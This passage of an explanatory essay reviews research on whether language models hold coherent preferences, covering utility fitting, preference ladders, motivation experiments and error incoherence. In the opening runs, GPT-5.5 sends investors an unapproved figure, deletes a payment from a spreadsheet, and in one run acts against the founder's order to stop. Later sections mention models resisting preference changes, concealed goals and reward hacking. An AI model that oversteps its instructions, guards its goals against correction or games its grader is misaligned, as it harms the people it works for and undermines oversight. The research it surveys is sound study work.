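- In one run, it sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved and removed the payment from a spreadsheet. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting.
- In another, it recognised that the figure was misleading and refused to send it.
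- In a third, it sent the figure but later found stronger evidence of fraud. It then alerted the lawyer and warned investors, although the founder had told it to stop.

The first run shows that an AI system can do serious harm without any goal of its own, since the founder supplied the aim. The difference between the runs is weaker evidence about whether GPT-5.5 has a single set of preferences, because the model saw different information each time, and an agent with fixed preferences may act differently when it learns more. To distinguish this from inconsistency, researchers have to give a model an identical task many times, which is how they measure error incoherence.

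## Whether AI systems behave more like utility maximisers as they improve

Researchers can test whether a model has stable preferences by asking it thousands of short questions about what it prefers, then checking whether a single ranking can account for its answers. If pressure to avoid exploitation makes advanced AI systems more like expected utility maximisers, as Bales thinks it could, the answers of better models should fit a single ranking more closely.

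### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes by answering "A" or "B". The pairs came from a list of 500 outcomes, including "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The researchers repeated each question and asked it in both orders, because a model's answer may vary between repetitions or depend on which outcome comes first.

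They then fitted a utility function using a method that Louis Thurstone, the psychologist who argued for several primary abilities, had devised in the 1920s. The method gives each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities, with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. Suppose the fall in poverty has a mean of 1.5, the kayak has a mean of 0.5, and both have a variance of 0.5. The fraction comes to 1, and Φ(1) is 84%, so the model should choose the fall in poverty 84% of the time. If the means were 2 apart, the figure would be 98%.

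If no set of curves fits a model's choices well, the choices don't form a consistent ranking. The fit improved as models became more capable, usually measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Circular preferences also became rarer. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. In the largest models, less than 1% of sets contained a cycle.

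Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the models valued gambles as expected utility theory requires. Some gambles had stated odds, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In others, the model had to judge the odds. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should be the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. For both kinds, the gap between the gamble's utility and the expected utility of its outcomes was smaller in more capable models. For gambles without stated odds, the correlation between the gap and the MMLU score was −0.68.

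This test is more demanding than it looks, because the way Mazeika and colleagues set the scale of utility doesn't guarantee that a model will value gambles at their expected utility. They set it by how consistently a model picks one outcome over another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used choices between gambles to set their scale, so gambles fit it automatically.

The models were still far from perfect maximisers. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility only a little over 60% of the time.

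The models' choices about time also suggest a kind of inconsistency. Mazeika and colleagues offered them $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of up to five years. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out, and this pattern was stronger in more capable models. People tend to discount the future in the same way, and it can make them change their minds. Suppose an agent divides any sum by 1 plus 0.1 for each month it has to wait:

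| Choice | Value of $1,000 | Value of $1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 now or $1,500 in 6 months | 1,000 | 938 |
| $1,000 in 12 months or $1,500 in 18 months | 455 | 536 |

The agent prefers the $1,500 when both sums are at least a year away. But if it uses the same curve a year later, it will switch to the $1,000. Its preferences could meet all the axioms at any one moment and still conflict with its earlier preferences. The experiment didn't follow models over time, so it can't show whether they would switch.

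How consistent the models look also depends on how the researchers treated the order of the options. When a model had no strong preference, it often chose the same letter whichever outcome the letter stood for. GPT-4o leaned towards A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, so they average the two orders and count the result as 50–50. The fitted utilities then predict the models' choices much better, which supports their interpretation. But an agent doing real tasks usually sees its options in only one order. Someone who knew which position it favoured could repeatedly put an only slightly worse offer there and lead it through a series of bad trades.

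All the models in this study came out by the end of 2024. If the trends continue, a superintelligence asked to choose between items on a list would give answers that fit one ranking almost perfectly. To predict its behaviour, we would also need to know that the ranking extends to new outcomes and guides what the system does.

### What happens when an outcome gets slightly better

Philosophers often point out that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) therefore tested whether models' preferences stay consistent when an outcome changes slightly. They used 100 "ladders", each made up of seven versions of an outcome from the earlier study, ordered from worst to best. One ladder in the accompanying slides describes how a person feels for ten minutes. The lowest step is a faint flicker of contentment, the middle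 step is being happy, and the highest is happiness more intense than anything the person has felt before.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, and people picked out 35 that needed revision. The researchers kept only ladders that another model, GPT-5.5, could reliably put in order. They then tested 16 configurations, counting the same model with reasoning on and off as two.

When choosing between two steps of the same ladder, models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. The researchers then compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, asking each question 20 times. As the ladder outcome improves, a model with consistent preferences should never become less likely to choose it over the same alternative. On average, models met this standard in only 59.5% of cases, with a range from 10.1% to 80.1%. For example, when the alternative was saving one alligator from death, GLM-4.5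 Hybrid became less likely to choose the person's happiness when it rose from the third step to the fourth, and again from the sixth to the seventh.

These results conflict less than they appear to with the low rate of cycles in the earlier study. A case fails if the chance of choosing the ladder outcome falls at any of six points. If each point had an independent 8% risk of a fall, only about 61% of cases would pass.

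A failure also doesn't always mean that a model has circular preferences. If its chance of choosing the ladder outcome falls from 95% to 90%, it still prefers that outcome to the alternative. A true cycle requires the chance to fall from above 50% to below it, and the 59.5% figure doesn't separate the two kinds of failure. However, Ajayi and colleagues report that models usually chose one side nearly every time, so some of the falls may be large. The test can also be too lenient, because a model passes if it chooses the alternative every time, however good the ladder outcome becomes. This may partly explain why Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, since its chance of choosing the ladder outcome hardly changed from step to step.

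Reasoning before answering helped most of the models for which the researchers report both settings:

| Model | Consistent with reasoning off | Consistent with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Model size had no clear effect. GPT-5.4 Mini was more consistent than the larger GPT-5.4 in both settings, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, scored 60.0%, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning on. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones might make the small models' values more consistent, but haven't tested this.

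The lowest score, 10.1%, came from the base version of GLM-4.5, which had learned to predict text but had not yet had post-training, the further training that turns a model into an assistant. Ajayi and colleagues see this as support for the view that a base model can play many characters and that post-training selects among them. But part of the difference may come from the scoring. They used the exact probabilities the base model gave to each answer, so even a tiny fall counted as a failure. The base model's results still followed a rising curve almost as closely as any other model's.

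Consistency also depended on the subject. With reasoning on, models passed 89% of the time on ladders about life and species, but only 39% on personal freedom and 43% on religion. People disagree a great deal about freedom and religion, so the models may have learned conflicting views from human writing. If so, a more capable model trained on the same writing could understand those views better without settling on one ranking.

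### Whether preferred outcomes motivate a model

GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life. Models could cause serious harm if they acted on preferences like this. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it had said it preferred.

The researchers first fitted utilities to the choices seven models made between outcomes, such as saving a certain number of people or animals. The utilities predicted new choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. They told each model that it was in a competition and that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from the top third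 of the model's ranking for one entry and from the bottom third for the other. Three AI judges compared the entries without knowing what was at stake.

An agent that maximised its fitted utility would put more effort into saving 60 giant pandas, if it ranked that highly, than into something it cared little about. But the entries with more at stake won only 51.2% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval, from 48.7% to 53.6%, includes 50%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Other changes to the instructions did affect quality:

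| Comparison | How often the first kind of entry won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome at stake, against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Told to make the greatest possible effort, against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| Told "You are a world-class essayist" (or similar), against "a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome at stake, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

Telling the models to try harder clearly improved their writing in 25 of the 28 combinations, so they had room to improve and the judges could detect improvement. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a summary of the study by one of its authors, reports no sign that a larger difference in utility had a larger effect, which makes it less likely that the preferred outcomes were just not attractive enough. It adds that even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives did not lead to better writing than a competition with nothing at stake.

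The models might also have realised that no sponsor existed. According to the same summary, evidence against this is that they wrote worse when the sponsor would fund something harmful, such as research on biological weapons, and rarely expressed doubt in their written reasoning. This is a reasonable reply, but developers train models to avoid helping with such projects, so a model could write worse out of habit without believing that the sponsor was real.

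The instruction to try harder led to longer texts with rarer words, but it may not have motivated the models either. They may have treated it as information about what the user wanted. If so, the experiment compared following an instruction with pursuing an outcome, and only the instruction made a difference.

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) found a closer match between what models report and what they do. They asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. The ratings were fairly stable when they repeated the question. Programming tasks tended to score high, and repetitive ones, such as counting from 1 to a billion, scored low. In separate sessions, the models had to choose one of two tasks and carry it out. They were more likely to choose the one they had rated higher. When a model chose the same task twice,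 it had rated that task about 12 points higher on average than the one it rejected.

Models also did better work on tasks they had rated highly, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.41. But *Do LLMs Have Desires?* points out that a model might rate a task highly because it expects to do it well. Telling the models that a task was futile or meaningless reliably made their work worse, while promises of money and other encouragement had mixed effects.

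The two studies are compatible because they vary different things. Nahum and colleagues compared different tasks, whereas Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed only what would follow from success. A system could prefer some kinds of task over others without having any goals in the wider world. The argument about convergent instrumental goals requires a system that acts for the sake of later results, and Zhou and Ackerman looked for this behaviour but did not find it.

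Their result doesn't rule out such goals in a much stronger system. A model trained to produce results over weeks of work might care about outcomes in a way that a model writing one essay doesn't. Training could also give it an aim, such as pleasing a grader, that its choices between options like pandas and policies wouldn't reveal. But the result weakens the case that a system maximises a utility function because the function fits its choices well. Mazeika and colleagues found, for example, that larger models were less willing to have their strong preferences reversed. This resembles the protection of goals that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, but a model that states a preference against a change may do nothing to prevent it.

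### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Researchers can also study what models do when they fail. A system that pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, while a muddled system should fail differently from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure the difference by splitting a model's error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

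Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is the average squared distance of its individual answers from their own average. Error incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. Suppose the right answer is 10:

| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 or 12, equally often | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

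Both models always miss by 2, but only the first always misses in the same direction. A model that answered 11 or 13 equally often would have a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 1, so its error incoherence would be 0.2.

Error incoherence is different from having incoherent preferences, so a result about one can't be used as a result about the other. An agent with circular preferences could make the same swaps in a money pump every time, while an agent with a perfectly consistent ranking could have an error incoherence of 1 if it sometimes made random mistakes.

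### Longer reasoning and larger models

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included science questions, general knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The models usually attempted each task at least 30 times. For the programming problems, the researchers recorded which automated checks each attempt passed so they could compare attempts.

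The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

Hägele and colleagues point out that variance usually builds up over a series of steps unless something corrects it. But a consistent bias can also build up, and if errors simply add together, it does so faster. Suppose that each step pushes an agent 0.1 in the wrong direction and adds an independent random error with a variance of 1:

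| Steps | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.09 |

An agent like this, with a weak but steady pull towards a wrong goal, would become less incoherent on longer tasks. The models became more incoherent, which is some evidence that they had no such pull. The evidence is limited because few of the tasks gave a model much opportunity to pursue a different goal.

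The researchers found two ways to make errors more consistent. Letting models reason for longer helped slightly, except with Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers to the same question helped much more, because an average of four answers has only a quarter of the variance of a single answer. But an agent can't usually combine several attempts at an action that is hard to undo, such as deleting a database.

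The effect of model size depended on how hard the questions were. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their error incoherence stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. Results were broadly similar for two other model families. Larger models made fewer errors overall, but their bias fell faster than their variance on hard questions. Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence "inconsistent" in their revised summary.

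### Training a model to be an optimiser

Hägele and colleagues tested the question under simpler conditions by training small models to imitate an optimiser. The optimiser was a program that starts on a valley-shaped mathematical surface and moves downhill in small steps to the lowest point. The models learned to predict each step from the current position. The researchers then let them take 2,048 steps on their own from thousands of starting points and recorded where they finished.

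Larger models finished closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it consistently over a long series of actions. If this were also true of advanced AI, systems would tend to learn the right objective before they could pursue it reliably.

Critics replied that the small models missed the lowest point because they could not follow the path, so their bias came from a lack of skill rather than a wrong goal. This objection seems right. The experiment shows how two kinds of error shrink when every training example points towards the correct target, but it doesn't show what happens when training leaves room for several targets. Its largest model also had only about 5 million parameters (the numbers a model learns), while the largest Qwen3 model in the other experiments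 had 32 billion.

### A survey of intelligence and coherence

The research grew out of an informal survey that co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein published in 2023. Four people listed a total of 60 AI models, living things, famous people and institutions. Five others ranked them by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell any of them his hypothesis. Within each category, entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

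Survey respondents judged how well an entity's behaviour could be explained as optimising "a single fixed utility function", whether it had a consistent set of goals, and whether it undermined itself. An entity can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. For example, a company may pursue many complicated goals without undermining itself, but it might still look less coherent than a thermostat because a thermostat's purpose is easier to state.

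The survey is therefore weak evidence that a superintelligence would be incoherent. It records the opinions of a few people, and the entities they judged differ in much more than intelligence. Large institutions, for example, may look incoherent because they consist of many people with different aims, which needn't be true of a single AI system, however intelligent.

### What critics say about error incoherence

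Many critics disliked the definition. A model with very little variance and almost no bias has an error incoherence close to 1, although it hardly ever makes a mistake. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to everything scores 0, which makes it look perfectly coherent. Variation also isn't always a fault, since a good player of rock, paper, scissors has to be unpredictable.

Hägele and colleagues responded by renaming their measure from "incoherence" to "error incoherence". They also clarified that it measures what kind of errors a model makes, not how many, and that it works only for tasks with a definite target. One of them argued that the highly accurate model in the critics' example would still be safer than one with consistent errors, because any wrong goal it pursued would probably change from one run to the next. This is a fair point about wrong goals that appear by chance,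 but it is less reassuring about a system that conceals its goal, which could answer correctly throughout the tests, apart from a few random slips, and still pursue that goal consistently when it had the opportunity.

Another objection is that splitting attempts into shorter and longer halves doesn't fully remove the effect of difficulty. A short argument may support only one or two plausible answers to a question, while longer arguments can support several. If so, the question itself would make longer attempts vary more, whichever model answered it. The comparison still shows that long reasoning and inconsistent errors go together, but not that the reasoning causes the inconsistency.

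One critic thought the measure combines several kinds of failure. Suppose an agent is told never to delete customers' files, but in a few of its runs it deletes some after hours of work. It may have lost track of the instruction, failed to check what the files were, or decided that finishing the job mattered more. All three would add to the variance. Researchers could distinguish them by repeating the instruction just before the decision, then giving the agent an easy way to check the files. Only failures that continued after both changes would suggest a problem with its priorities. Hägele and colleagues accept that describing complex incoherent behaviour in more natural settings remains an important problem.

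The critics also doubted that trends in these models could predict how a superintelligence would fail. Hägele and colleagues argue that a language model doesn't naturally act as an optimiser and that training it to do so takes considerable effort. Critics replied that models also need considerable training to write grammatical English, which they do very well, and that companies are working to train optimisers because they want agents that can finish long projects. A co-author responded that companies try to reduce the total number of errors, not change the mix of error types, and that measured trends are a better guide than thought experiments.

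Both sides could be right, because a superintelligence might fail very rarely at the tasks people trained it to do, while its few failures still varied from run to run. It would then be a much better optimiser than any current model, even though its error incoherence was high.

### When training rewards the wrong result

Error incoherence also depends on whose target the researchers use. Suppose people want the answer 10, but a faulty grader gives the highest reward for 12. A weak model might answer 7 or 17 equally often, while a strong one has learned to answer 12 every time:

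| | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, measured against 10 | 4 | 25 | 0.86 |
| Strong model, measured against 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong model, measured against 12 | 0 | 0 | No error to divide |

The strong model has no error by the grader's standard, but it does have error by the standard people care about, and all of that error is consistent. Hägele and colleagues believe their own tasks had no serious mismatch between the two standards. They worry that where a mismatch exists, it would cause most of the remaining error as models improve, because the other sources of error would shrink and this one would not. They therefore think their results make it more important to study reward hacking and badly chosen training goals.
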